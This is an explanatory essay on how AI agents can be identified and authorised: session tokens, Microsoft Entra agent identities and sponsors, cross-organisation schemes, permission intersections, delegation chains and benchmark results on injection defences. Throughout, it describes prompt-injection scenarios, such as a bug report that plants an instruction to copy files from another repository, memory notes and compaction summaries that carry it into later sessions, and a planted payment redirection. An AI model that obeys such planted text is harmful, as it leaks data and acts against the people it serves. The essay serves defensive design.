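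A session that starts with narrow permissions can request more when it needs them, but Alice then has to approve or refuse each request. If she opens ten sessions a day and each makes three requests, she gets 30, nearly all of them harmless, and she will probably stop reading them. NIST compares this consent fatigue to attacks in which someone with a stolen password triggers login prompts until the user gives in. Kasselman and colleagues' rule that a click in the assistant's window isn't enough could make the two more alike, because they suggest sending a notification to the user's phone instead.

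The requests may also be hard to judge. In Chen and colleagues' picnic example, the assistant asks on Tuesday afternoon for permission to book a park and write to the calendar. The user gave the instruction on Monday, and the consent screen lists only the permissions, so the request could look like phishing to her. She can grant or deny it, but she can't ask which park the assistant chose or what it costs.

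Giving each session its own permissions doesn't require Alice to approve each session, though. She has already approved 10 repositories, so the provider could request a token for repository A alone without asking her. She would have to decide only when a session needed more access than she had approved. Someone or something still has to pick repository A, but picking too few repositories would cause a delay or an extra request without exposing any files. A request for more access deserves more suspicion if the session has already read a stranger's text, and a consent screen could show Alice whether it has.

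### Where a session begins and ends

Products can interrupt a session or alter its context, and McGuinness doesn't fix when an instance's lifetime ends.

He does cover a change of model. If the provider switches the session's main model, the attester must issue a new statement before the session gets more tokens, but the identifier stays the same. Sending single operations to another model doesn't count as a change. Tokens already issued keep the old model's name until they expire, so a code host that requires a certain model version can briefly be wrong about which model is running. This rule defines a session by its history rather than by its current model, so an investigator who finds one identifier in the log may be looking at the work of two models.

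It is less settled whether a resumed session is still the same session. Alice might close the bug session on Friday and reopen it on Monday with the whole conversation restored. If the provider gives the reopened session a new identifier, revoking Friday's identifier doesn't affect Monday's work, even though the planted sentence is still in the context. Keeping the old identifier avoids this. Some conversations can also branch, so that two sessions continue from the same restored text. A security team that revokes one would need to know about the other.

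When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, many programs compact it by replacing the older part with a summary. The session continues under the same name, but the summary may record "copy the files from C" as part of the task and leave out that a stranger wrote it. If it does, neither the model nor a monitoring program reading the context could tell the instruction from one that Alice gave.

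Memory is the most serious difficulty because it undermines the separation between sessions, which was the reason for treating each session as an agent. Some assistants save notes in one session and read them in later ones. If the bug session saved a note that related code is in repository C and that the assistant should always copy it, the documentation session could act on the note without ever opening the bug report. Its identifier would be new, and its own log entries would show nothing unusual before the copying began. The provider could record which session wrote each note, so that an investigator could trace the copying back to the bug session, or delete the notes of any session it revokes. It could also switch memory off, which would restore the separation, but Alice would then have to explain her company's coding conventions again in every session.

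## The agent as an account holder in its own right

An assistant that carries notes from one session to the next looks like one lasting thing, and the fourth answer treats it that way. On this view, an agent has its own entry in the company's directory (the central list of accounts), its own permissions, someone to look after it, and a date on which its access ends. It is distinct from both a person and an ordinary service such as a payroll program.

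Suppose Alice sets up a maintenance agent. Every night it checks whether the company's code relies on outdated libraries, and during the day it answers colleagues' questions about what it found. It keeps notes on which updates have caused trouble. The administrators let it read every repository, including ones that Alice can't open. The earlier answers fit this agent badly because it has access that Alice lacks, it outlasts any session, and the program that runs it may run other agents too.

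Microsoft argues for the fourth answer by comparing agents to cars. No manufacturer would ship a car without a vehicle identification number, and every agent likewise needs an identity so that a company can track it and control its access. South compares an agent inside a company to a "non-human employee", which the company has to offboard properly when the work ends.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

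Entra is the Microsoft service in which many companies keep their staff accounts. Each company's directory is called a tenant. Entra Agent ID adds a kind of account for agents, called an agent identity. Microsoft offers it to all Entra customers, though some of the controls need further licences.

An agent identity has an identifier, which Entra generates, and a display name, which people can change. It has no password or key. Every agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials for all the agents made from it. Microsoft gives the example of a company that buys a sales assistant. The company adds one blueprint to its tenant, and the teams for North America, South America, large customers, small businesses and startups each get an agent identity made from it. An administrator can then withdraw a permission from all five agents at once, or disable them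 all.

When Alice asks the maintenance agent to do something for her, the software gets its access token in roughly three steps, as summarised in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page on Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

1. Alice signs in, and the application she is using gets a token addressed to the blueprint.
2. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and gets a second token, which is valid only for this blueprint and this one agent identity.
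3. Entra checks both tokens and issues a third for the code host. Its subject is Alice and its actor is the agent identity.

This arrangement keeps keys out of the individual agents, but someone who stole the blueprint's credential could presumably get tokens for every agent made from that blueprint. Microsoft supports stronger kinds of credential but also allows a plain client secret, which works for anyone who has a copy.

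### Why an agent might need a user account

Some software works only with user accounts. A company's email system gives mailboxes to users, its licences belong to users, and some services refuse any token that doesn't represent a user. For colleagues to ask the maintenance agent questions in the company chat, the agent may need its own user account there.

Microsoft therefore lets a company pair an agent identity with a user account for the agent. Each agent identity can have at most one such account, and neither can be re-paired later. The account can join groups and hold licences like an employee's, and its tokens carry a marker so that services treat it as a user. But it has no password or passkey, and the agent can sign in to it only with a token issued to its agent identity. The account also can't hold the powerful administrator roles.

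So the maintenance agent can reach a service in three ways.

| | For Alice | As itself | Through its user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears as the subject | Alice, with the agent as actor | The agent identity | The agent's user account |
| Where the permissions come from | Alice's rights, as far as she or an administrator has delegated them | Rights granted to the agent | Rights, groups and licences granted to the account |
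| Example | Alice asks it to open a fix in repository A | The nightly check | Answering questions in the company chat |

The subject of the token also determines which of the company's access rules apply. According to Entra Diff, a rule aimed at agent identities doesn't cover an agent's work for a signed-in user, because the user is then the subject. A rule aimed at all users doesn't cover agents' user accounts either, so an administrator who wants to cover them has to select agents explicitly.

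An agent with its own user account poses one of the same dangers as an agent with a borrowed login. Microsoft warns that, if compromised, it might attend meetings under false pretences or send messages as a trusted member of the team. Colleagues who get a chat message from the maintenance agent may not consider that a stranger's text could have shaped it. For this reason, Microsoft recommends giving an agent a user account only where a system requires one.

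### When an organisation has never heard of the agent

The maintenance agent finds a fault in an outside supplier's library and needs to report it in the supplier's bug tracker. Its directory entry doesn't help, because Entra issues tokens to an agent identity only in the tenant that created that identity. The supplier could add the agent's blueprint to its own tenant, if the blueprint allows that, and create a local identity there. But the supplier would have to use Entra and approve the blueprint in advance, and the agent would then have two identities in two directories.

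Otherwise somebody has to vouch for the agent, and the proposals differ over who that should be.

The Model Context Protocol originally relied on dynamic client registration, in which a program sends its details to an authorisation server and gets back a `client_id`. No administrator has to approve the registration, which is useful when any assistant might connect to any service. South finds that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients, with nothing to link each one to a real developer or company. An attacker can also overload a server with registrations. If a client registered as "maintenance agent", the supplier couldn't tell it from an impostor's client with the same name. Only the program is anonymous, though. If Alice signs in during the connection, the supplier knows that she approved it, but nobody signs in for a nightly check.

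**The owner of a web address vouches for the program.** With client metadata, the program's `client_id` is a web address, such as `https://provider.example/assistant`. The authorisation server fetches a description of the program from that address, so whoever controls `provider.example` vouches for the description. An impostor could still present the same address, unless the program must also prove that it holds a key listed in the description. Carleton mentions that combination as an option for his design.

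The supplier now recognises the provider's program, but the supplier can't tell Alice's company from the provider's other customers, or the maintenance agent from the coding assistant if both use the same address. South thinks client metadata improves on self-registration but still falls short of an identifier for an agent.

Signed web requests also require websites to trust the provider. Under Web Bot Auth, the software attaches a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a website, and the site checks that the request comes from a known provider. South calls it a "passport for agents", and it is meant for public web pages, where there may be no access token. It would have given Amazon a way to recognise Perplexity's assistant that was much harder to fake than a line of text naming the browser. But it works only if the provider chooses to sign, and Perplexity didn't want to identify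 its assistant. South expects signing to become attractive as websites block more bots, since unsigned agents may be shut out, but he also worries about how two tiers of access would affect the web's openness.

**The platform identifies the individual agent.** Under Carleton's Workload Authorization Grant, described earlier, the supplier can recognise the maintenance agent itself. The platform that hosts the agent must use a separate signing authority, or issuer, for each customer, so the platform's signature identifies both the agent and the company it belongs to. The supplier can write a rule for that agent alone or for every agent the platform lists in a given group.

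Carleton's design avoids the anonymous registrations, but someone has to set up trust in the issuer before the first request, so it doesn't help with strangers. The supplier also has to trust the platform's statements about its agents. Carleton hasn't settled how an agent should prove possession of a key, so a thief who copied a signed statement could use it until it expired, which in his example is five minutes after issue.

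Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, is developing AAuth, a protocol designed around agents. In the current design, whose details may well change, each agent signs its requests with its own key, so a service can recognise it without registering it first. A web domain vouches for the agent's identifier.

Decentralised identifiers go further and do not need a directory or provider. Each identifier points to a published document listing its keys, so a service can check a signature without asking the organisation using the agent. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, approved the specification in 2022. A comment sent to NIST by developers on the AT Protocol, the system beneath the social network Bluesky, describes more than 40 agents that use such identifiers there. The comment lists one of those agents, Astral, as its primary author.

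A decentralised identifier lets a supplier check that today's visitor holds the same keys as last month's, but it doesn't show who the visitor is, and anyone can create one. The AT Protocol developers have added a way to link an agent to its operator. The agent publishes a record naming its operator, the operator publishes a matching record, and others are meant to believe the claim only if both exist. Either side can withdraw by deleting its record. A supplier that accepts strangers on these terms would have to rely mostly on the operator's reputation and the agent's past conduct.

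| Scheme | What the supplier recognises | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Self-registration | One registration of a program | Published OAuth standard |
| Client metadata | The provider's program | Draft of the IETF's OAuth working group |
| Signed web requests | The provider | IETF proposal, as of October 2025 |
| Workload Authorization Grant | One lasting agent and the company it works for | Individual's draft, mostly placeholders, expires February 2027 |
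| AAuth | One agent, by its key | Individual's draft, submitted to the OAuth working group |
| Decentralised identifiers | Whoever holds the agent's keys | W3C standard, in use on the AT Protocol |

None of these schemes identifies Alice unless she also signs in or the agent presents a token that names her. They don't necessarily identify the session either, although a platform could issue a separate identifier for each session. A supplier that received a strange bug report could usually complain to somebody, but it would need the platform's records to tell which night's work had gone wrong.

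### After Alice has left

When Alice resigns and the company closes her account, the maintenance agent still runs that night as usual. This is the case the fourth answer handles best. Under the account answer, the agent would probably have stopped when her login was closed, or somebody would have left her account open to keep the agent running.

**The name in the log** is the agent's. The code host can record the agent identity as the subject, and Alice doesn't appear because she took no part in the request. But Microsoft says that Entra's audit logs don't separate agents from other accounts by default. An action by an agent identity looks like one by an ordinary application, and an action by an agent's user account looks like one by a user, so an investigator has to look up the identifier to tell which it was. For the sign-in logs, however, Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*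 describes a filter for agents.

**The agent's permissions** are those that administrators granted to it. Its work on Alice's behalf should end, since she can no longer sign in. If the company granted the agent access through an access package, a bundle of permissions with an approval process, that access can have an end date. Microsoft notifies the person responsible, here Alice's successor, as the date approaches, and the access lapses if that person does nothing. A permission granted directly, with no end date, would remain in place.

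**Switching the agent off** has different effects depending on which entry someone disables. Disabling the agent identity stops the maintenance agent, while disabling the blueprint also stops every other agent made from it. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* gives separate steps for each. If someone disables only the user account, the agent would disappear from the chat but its agent identity could still get tokens and act, as Rencore, a vendor whose software checks for this mistake, points out. Deleting the agent identity leaves behind a user account that can't sign in, and an administrator has to delete it by hand.

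An agent is harder to switch off at outside services than inside the company. Under Carleton's draft, the platform stops signing for a retired agent, and the agent's remaining access ends when its last statement and tokens expire. The supplier does not yet receive notice that the agent has gone for good. The bug reports the agent filed also need a new owner, a problem Carleton leaves to others. If the agent had registered itself, its registration could stay at the supplier with nobody to ask about it. South wants the company's directory to send a removal notice to every connected service, because an agent that has only lost its current credentials may still have an entry somewhere that an attacker could revive. A proposed extension of the staff-account standard would let companies list and remove agents in this way, but it is still an individual draft.

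### Who answers for the entry

Every new agent identity needs a sponsor. In Microsoft's scheme the sponsor is the person who knows what the agent is for and decides whether the company still needs it. The agent may also have an owner, usually a developer, who manages the technical settings. Alice would be the sponsor by default because she created the agent.

Microsoft's documentation is unclear about what happens to the sponsorship when she leaves. Its governance overview says that the sponsorship passes automatically to her manager, but its instructions for administrators list the transfer as an optional task in the company's procedure for leavers. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says that without such a procedure the transfer still takes place, but silently, so the agent keeps its permissions and no human "actively knows they are now responsible".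 The consultancy Simform reads the instructions literally and concludes that, without the task, the agent would go on running under a former employee's name. In either case, a company that has not prepared for her departure has an agent that nobody knows they should be watching. A company could find out what happens in its own tenant by closing a test account.

The rules on sponsors are the strongest grounds for objecting that a directory entry can hide who is responsible for an agent. Every entry has a sponsor, so it looks complete. But Microsoft allows the sponsor to be a manager who has never heard of the agent, a group whose members each assume that another is dealing with it, or a guest from another company. An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors.

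Defenders of directory entries can reply that a sponsor who knows little about an agent can still stop it, which is mostly what an emergency requires. According to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), Microsoft has documented since September 2026 that sponsors can disable an agent but can't enable it again. This makes sense because a mistaken shutdown does less harm than a mistaken restart. Microsoft is also previewing policies that make people reconfirm their agents periodically and that require a minimum number of sponsors.

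Another preview policy sends a notice after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. That would remove abandoned experiments, but the maintenance agent works every night and would never trigger it. A busy agent with an absent sponsor needs periodic reconfirmation instead. Listing a sponsor in a directory doesn't settle whether the sponsor is legally responsible for what the agent does.

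### The same name after the agent has changed

A year later the maintenance agent may run on a different model, follow rewritten instructions and draw on notes from hundreds of nights. Its identifier would be the same, but the security team's original tests would no longer show how it behaves. None of the basic components that Microsoft lists for an agent identity records the model, instructions or memory.

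Astral argues in the comment that an agent's identity is inseparable from what the agent is authorised to do, so a model that can only read a social network is a different entity from the same model with write access, tools and memory, even if both use the same decentralised identifier. Taken literally, this means that every new permission would create a new agent, and the log would lose the continuity that a lasting name is supposed to provide. Astral also asks for an agent's memories to travel with its identity when it moves between hosts, which assumes that it is still the same agent after the move. Astral's proposal that identity records describe the agent's tools and limits as well as its name is more workable.

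A provider can replace an agent's model between one night's check and the next, whereas Alice's employer couldn't replace her judgement overnight. This limits the common reply that people change too, as Alice did when she learned new skills and formed new habits during her years at the company while keeping the same staff number. Microsoft's comparison with cars is more helpful. A car keeps its identification number after a new engine, and a buyer uses the number to look up the car's history. The number doesn't prove that the brakes work, which is why cars also have inspections.

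SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), another response to NIST, builds a similar division into the design. The agent keeps a lasting identity that belongs to its organisation, so that others can attribute actions to it. Its permissions are short-lived and cover a single task or session. The maintenance agent would keep its name for years and receive fresh permissions every night. SpruceID sells software for such credentials, but the division is sensible whoever supplies it, because an agent that changes for the worse won't hold permanent permissions.

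If the system that issues the nightly permissions checks only the agent's name, it will give the new model the same permissions as the old one. South wants an agent's identity to include its model, version and capabilities, so that a company could, for example, require new tests before an updated agent gets write access. That would work for models and perhaps for instructions. Memory is more difficult because it changes every night, and a single planted note can matter more than a new model. Astral's comment suggests logging changes to memory as well as actions.

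SpruceID also ties the lasting identity to the agent's hardware, software and owner, and it's unclear how much of this can change before the company should issue a new identity. A sensible rule might require a new test when the model changes and probably a new name when the owner changes, because the supplier's trust in the agent was partly trust in the company that owned it. Decentralised identifiers make a change of owner easy to miss, since whoever gains control of the keys also gains the reputation attached to the name. Carleton prevents a different substitution by requiring that platforms never give a retired agent's identifier to a new agent.

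### Several agents under one entry

Several agents can share one directory entry. In Foundry, Microsoft's tool for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and each gets its own only when somebody publishes it. If Alice builds the maintenance agent in the same project as a colleague's experimental agent, the two have the same permissions during development and appear under the same name in the log. An attacker who planted an instruction in the experimental agent could use any access that Alice had obtained for the maintenance agent.

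Sharing an identity is probably tolerable for drafts that handle test data, but developers often try out agents on real repositories. A company could keep unrelated drafts in separate projects. A milder form of the problem remains after publication, because one identity can cover many sessions at once.

It makes more sense to keep one directory entry for the maintenance agent and add a session identifier to its tokens, as McGuinness's draft does for the coding assistant, than to give every session its own entry. Microsoft says that agent identities suit "scale and ephemerality rather than permanence", but its limits make an entry per session impractical for a busy agent. Other companies' platforms that create agents without a user's involvement can make only 250 identities from one blueprint. According to Simform, a directory holds 50,000 objects by default, including staff and devices, or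 300,000 once the company has verified its web domain. A company that added 1,000 entries a day and never deleted any would fill the smaller directory in less than 50 days. With an entry per session, the company would also lose the directory's main advantage, which is that a person can learn what an agent is for and remember to review it.

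## Whose permissions limit what an agent may do

The maintenance agent can read repositories that Alice can't open, and the coding assistant can read only 10 of the 40 that she can. Both sometimes act for her. The code host could decide whether to allow their requests based on Alice's permissions, the program's permissions, or some combination of the two, and these options lead to different decisions.

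### Three sets of permissions

Each possible limit is a set of actions, such as reading repository C or writing to repository A.

- U is what the user may do. Alice may read 40 repositories and write to 12.
- A is what the program may do. The assistant may read 10 repositories and write to 4. (The set has nothing to do with repository A, which always has the word "repository" in front of it here.)
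- T is what the task needs. To fix the bug, the assistant needs to read and write in repository A.

The symbol ∩ stands for the overlap of sets. U ∩ A contains the actions that both Alice and the assistant may perform, and U ∩ A ∩ T contains only those that the task also needs.

| Limit | What the assistant may do for Alice | What the planted instruction can copy | What Bob may do through the assistant |
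|---|---|---|---|
| U | Read 40, write to 12 | Files from B and C | Read 3, write to none |
| A | Read 10, write to 4 | Files from C | Read 10, write to 4 |
| U ∩ A | Read 10, write to 4 | Files from C | Read 3, write to none |
| U ∩ A ∩ T | Read and write in repository A | Nothing from B or C | Read whichever of his 3 his task needs |

The code host can apply only the limits it has information about. If the assistant borrows Alice's login, the code host sees only her name and can apply only her permissions, U. If a program acts for itself, the code host sees only the program's name and can apply only the program's permissions, A. A token with Alice in `sub` and the assistant in `client_id` lets the code host work out U ∩ A, whether the agent is a program or an account holder in the directory. None of these credentials identifies the task. To apply the task's limit, T, the assistant needs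 a token that covers only repository A, which is easiest to arrange when the agent is a single session.

For Alice, U ∩ A equals A, because all of the assistant's 10 repositories are among her 40. Including U matters when the person asking lacks some of the program's permissions. With A as the only limit, Bob could read 7 more repositories through the assistant than he can on his own, and write to 4, though nobody at the company decided to give him that access. Alice would gain access in the same way through the maintenance agent.

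U also has to mean what the user may do at the time of the request. If Alice moved to another team last week and lost access to repository C, her old approval may still list it, so the code host needs to look up her current permissions.

### Bob and the confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a program, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the billing records. One customer chose the billing file for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this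 because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the customer didn't.

Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made and rejects them all. Refusing to write to any file in that directory would also block customers with a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing the billing file by name would mean changing the compiler whenever the directory gained another sensitive file. In his view the code was correct when first written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the customer's, and no way to specify which one to use.

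When Bob gives the assistant a task, its permissions come from two sources. The employer approved the assistant for 10 repositories, and Bob has access to 3. Allowing a request only if both Bob's permissions (U) and the assistant's (A) cover it, written U ∩ A, prevents the assistant from confusing the two.

However, if U ∩ A had applied to everything the compiler did, the compiler couldn't have recorded statistics, because customers had no right to write to that file. Similarly, if the assistant keeps a record of its work where Bob can't write, it has to use its own authority for the record and Bob's for his task. Tymshare tried something like this with a new function that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. But some programs soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. An assistant that holds one token for itself and another for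 each user switches between authorities in the same way.

Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use a separate one for its statistics. A customer who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability to hand over for that file, and knowing its name would be useless.

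Capabilities suit agents well. At present, the assistant's tool call contains the name of a repository as text, and the assistant's broad token makes any of 10 names work, including one supplied by a stranger's bug report. If Alice instead started the session with a capability for repository A only, the words "repository C" in the report would not let the session open it. Handing over only what the task needs would therefore enforce T without a separate rule, as long as whoever starts the session knows what to hand over.

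Hardy warns that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Alice's employer already has access lists and OAuth, so it too would be adding capabilities to older mechanisms.

### How authority passes along a chain

The bug session passes some of its authority to sub-agents. Under OAuth Token Exchange, a sub-agent trades Alice's token and its own for one that records both, as in the session design described earlier. It can also request a particular service and scope. Jones and colleagues define an optional field for Alice's token, `may_act`, which names a party that may act for her, so the authorisation server can reject others. The new token has its own scope and expiry time, and lasts a minute in one of their examples.

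A service can also exchange a token that it has received. Suppose the code host passes the sub-agent's request to a separate program that stores the files, and exchanges the token first. Simplified, the file store would receive this:

```
{
  "sub":   "alice",
  "aud":   "file-store",
  "scope": "read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "code-host",
    "act": {
      "sub": "bug-report-reader",
      "act": { "sub": "bug-session" }
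    }
  }
}
```

As in the sub-agent's own token, the latest actor is on the outside.

Of the actors in the chain, only the current one counts in access decisions, so the file store may consider Alice and the code host but must treat the sub-agent and the session as history. It therefore can't apply the assistant's limit of 10 repositories or refuse a request because a sub-agent in the chain has read a stranger's text. The code host has to make those checks before it passes the request on, or the authorisation server has to write the result into the new token's scope. A scope of "read" wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't name any repositories.

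The Token Exchange standard doesn't enforce Otsuka and colleagues' rule that authority must never grow along a chain. Jones and colleagues mention a narrower token as one possible result of an exchange, but they make the requested scope optional and only suggest limiting scope as a protection against abuse. A sensible authorisation server would refuse to issue a token wider than the one submitted, but only because of its own policy. The file store couldn't tell whether a token had been widened, since the token lists the earlier actors without their scopes. Chen and colleagues describe the same weakness between companies, where the receiving company has to trust a policy it can't inspect.

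Their claim that no standard exists for nesting `act` entries is too strong, because Jones and colleagues define the nesting and give an example. The standard lacks a common way to check the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes six profiles for preserving and validating the chain. The profiles differ partly in how much of the history they disclose.

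Another approach is to let a token's holder produce a more restricted version of it. South describes two formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, in which this doesn't require contacting the issuer. A session could then give each sub-agent a narrower token immediately, whereas Token Exchange requires a request to the authorisation server each time. However, Token Exchange keeps policy under the central server's control and makes access easier to withdraw.

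*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds on Hardy's idea, issuing tokens centrally and checking the chain of delegation. A policy engine issues a signed capability token for each tool call, and an agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. The delegated token must keep the same action and resource. It can't allow more calls or last longer than the original, and each further delegation uses up some of a fixed allowance. A gateway in front of the tool checks every link back to the token that the policy engine issued. In controlled tests, it rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. The first token has to be narrow already, because an agent with a token for 10 repositories can't pass on access to just one.

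Some chains of agents don't fit a rule that rights can only narrow at each step. In an insurance example from Chen and colleagues, one agent takes in a claim, a second verifies it, a third decides on it and a fourth pays the customer. The verifying agent should have no power to make payments, and the paying agent should not see the customer's policy. Under the narrowing rule, the first agent would need the power to pay so that the last could inherit it. It seems better for the paying agent to get that power from the insurer and to receive from the chain only the approved claim, which fixes the amount and the recipient. The insurer would work out U ∩ A ∩ T separately for each agent, where T is that agent's part of the task.

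### Requests with no user behind them

Nobody asks the maintenance agent to run its nightly check, so there is no U. If the code host treated U as an empty set, the overlap would also be empty and the agent could do nothing. The usual solution is to leave U out and apply A ∩ T.

Chen and colleagues describe a case where limiting an agent to a person's permissions would make no sense. A security agent finds malware on an employee's laptop, ends that employee's sessions across the company, cuts the laptop off from the network and suspends the account. The only user involved is the employee, whose permissions shouldn't limit the response. The agent needs broad powers that someone approved in advance, so protection has to come from choosing A and T carefully.

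T is often easier to write for unattended work, because the job is the same every time. The nightly check needs to read the list of libraries in each repository, and an administrator can write that down once.

South describes a harder case, an agent that arranges equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee over days or weeks. The agent must keep working when the person who started it is away, and South wants it to have a lasting identity of its own. If a step needs an exception, such as a signing bonus above the normal limit, the agent should ask the right manager through a separate channel and continue with the other steps while it waits.

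The maintenance agent works under both rules because it also answers colleagues' questions during the day. When Bob asks, U ∩ A should apply. If the program fails to obtain Bob's token and uses its own, the code host will treat the request as unattended work and apply only A. The program should stop with an error instead, and the administrators can give the nightly job a separate identifier so that the code host can distinguish it from daytime requests.

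### Agents that several people share

South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see everyone's salary, but the other members of the channel are not. If the agent works with the officer's permissions, its answers can reveal salaries to the whole channel. South finds no popular protocol that supports shared agents, and no standard way to limit a shared agent to the permissions that all its users have in common.

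Suppose the coding assistant shares a channel with Alice and Bob and may use only the repositories that it and everyone in the channel can read. Alice can read 40 repositories, the assistant 10 and Bob 3. Alice and the assistant can both read Bob's 3, so the assistant is limited to those. If a colleague with no repository access joins, the assistant can no longer answer questions about the code, but the colleague can probably scroll up and read its earlier answers.

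For writing, the rule seems too strict. Bob can't write to any repository, so the overlap for writing is empty, and Alice couldn't ask for a bug fix in a channel that Bob reads. But Bob gains nothing when the assistant changes a repository at Alice's request. A more sensible rule would limit what the assistant may change by the permissions of the person asking, and what it may reveal by the permissions of the audience. When the assistant writes to repository A, the audience is everyone who can read A, rather than the people in the channel, so text from repository C shouldn't end up there unless all of them may read C too.

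This requires the assistant to know where its output will go before it reads anything. Text from earlier in a session can also reach the wrong person. Once the assistant has read repository C for Alice, it may use that text to answer Bob's next question in the same session, without sending the code host a request that could fail. A company could give each person a separate session, send answers that rely on wider permissions privately, or apply the narrow overlap from the start. South expects finer permissions and rules based on attributes such as a person's department to help, but sees complications in any implementation.

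### Harm within the permitted set

In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a man lets his research assistant use his subscription to a database of academic papers. The assistant downloads hundreds of papers for a literature review, which looks like an attack, so the database locks his account. Each download was within U ∩ A ∩ T, because he was entitled to download papers, the assistant had his permission, and the task required it. These sets specify which actions are allowed but not how many times, so the database would also need a numerical limit, such as 100 papers an hour for the assistant.

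A planted instruction can also call for the same type of action as the task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) analyses 18 failures of a system that restricts agents by type of action. In 14, the attack used the same type of action as the legitimate task, so the restriction couldn't block the attack without also blocking the task. In the other four, the policy should have forbidden a combination of actions and didn't.

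Suresh and Gao deal with part of this problem by checking where a sensitive value came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the agent reads a record in which an attacker has planted an instruction to pay the attacker instead. Both payments are of the kind the user asked for. The policy marks the recipient as sensitive, and the system refuses the payment if the recipient's details appear only in sources the policy doesn't trust. If the user had named the recipient in the instruction, the payment would go through. The check makes T more precise by narrowing "may make a payment" to something close to "may pay this person".

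It is less useful for the bug fix, because the assistant is supposed to write new code, which doesn't appear word for word in any source, and a harmful change would be the same type of action as a good one. The employer would still need either a person to review changes to repository A or tests that the assistant can't edit.

### Working out the task's permissions in advance

T can limit an agent only if somebody has worked it out, which Kasselman and colleagues leave out of scope. Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension mentioned earlier, can express a permission as specific as one payment of 50 dollars to one recipient. Chen and colleagues point out that the extension assumes the program knows those details when it asks, but an agent often discovers them while it works. They suggest that the user could instead approve bounds, such as at most 100 dollars for picnic supplies within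 10 miles. The agent would then make specific requests as needed, and the authorisation server would check each one against the bounds.

South suggests using AI to translate the user's plain-language instruction into precise rules, which ordinary software would then enforce. The agent would stay within the rules even if it misunderstood the instruction. The hard part is then translating the instruction correctly, and recent experiments give some idea of how well AI does this.

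Suresh and Gao avoided the problem by writing the rules themselves. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while some of what it reads contains planted instructions. They wrote a policy for each area from the descriptions of its tools and tasks, and didn't change it once testing began. They did much the same for InjecAgent, a second benchmark with 1,054 attacked cases. The last column of the table shows the drop in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack.

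| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without the system | With it | Ordinary tasks lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 |

The reductions are large, but Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, and their policies drew on task descriptions that a real employer wouldn't have. The results also don't isolate the effect of T, because the system combines several checks, including the one on where a value came from. Suresh and Gao say some of the remaining attacks succeeded because of gaps in the policies, while others aimed only to change what the agent told the user, which a check on tool calls can't stop.

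They also compared their system with an earlier one, Progent, in which the model writes a policy at the start of each task. The agent completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 78.35% with their system. Under attack the gap was wider, at 59.64% and 74.88%. They explain that Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had anticipated, and so blocked legitimate calls. One would expect this if T is hard to write in advance. However, *Bounded Agents* reports that Progent did about as well as the system it proposes. Neither let any attack succeed, and under attack the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks with Progent and 58.8% with the other system.

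A much smaller experiment isolates the effect of scope better. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, did AgentDojo tasks with either broad permissions or permissions that researchers had written for the task. In one version, the two runs were identical until the permissions made a difference, and the rate of successful attacks was 58.3 percentage points higher with broad permissions. When the runs were independent, the difference was 33.3 points. The design implies that there were only six tasks. In one, the model never reached the planted text, and it never completed another. The effect on ordinary work was too uncertain to interpret, with a range from 50 points in one direction to 25 in the other.

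*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) instead describes training the model to use no more authority than a task needs. On kinds of task that were absent from training, the trained model stayed within its proper authority in all 1,020 runs, compared with 689 for the untrained model. On a wider set of 500 tasks, it still completed 99.27%. These results are for the most stable of three trained versions. On a routine set of tasks, that version completed 97.63% safely, and the other two about 86%. Training could make an assistant ask for less, but it puts the limit inside the model, which planted text can influence, so the code host would still need its own check.

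In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how well software can predict T, the permissions a task needs, from the instruction alone. The test used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission had a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 would have a total weight of 31.

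When each agent was limited to what its department might ever need, that total fell by 27.9%. Adding the predictions for each task increased the reduction to 84.4%. The department limit corresponds roughly to U or A and the task predictions to T, so most of the reduction came from T. But 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% includes those mistaken removals. No agent carried out the tasks, so the result shows how much access the method removes, not how many attacks it would stop.

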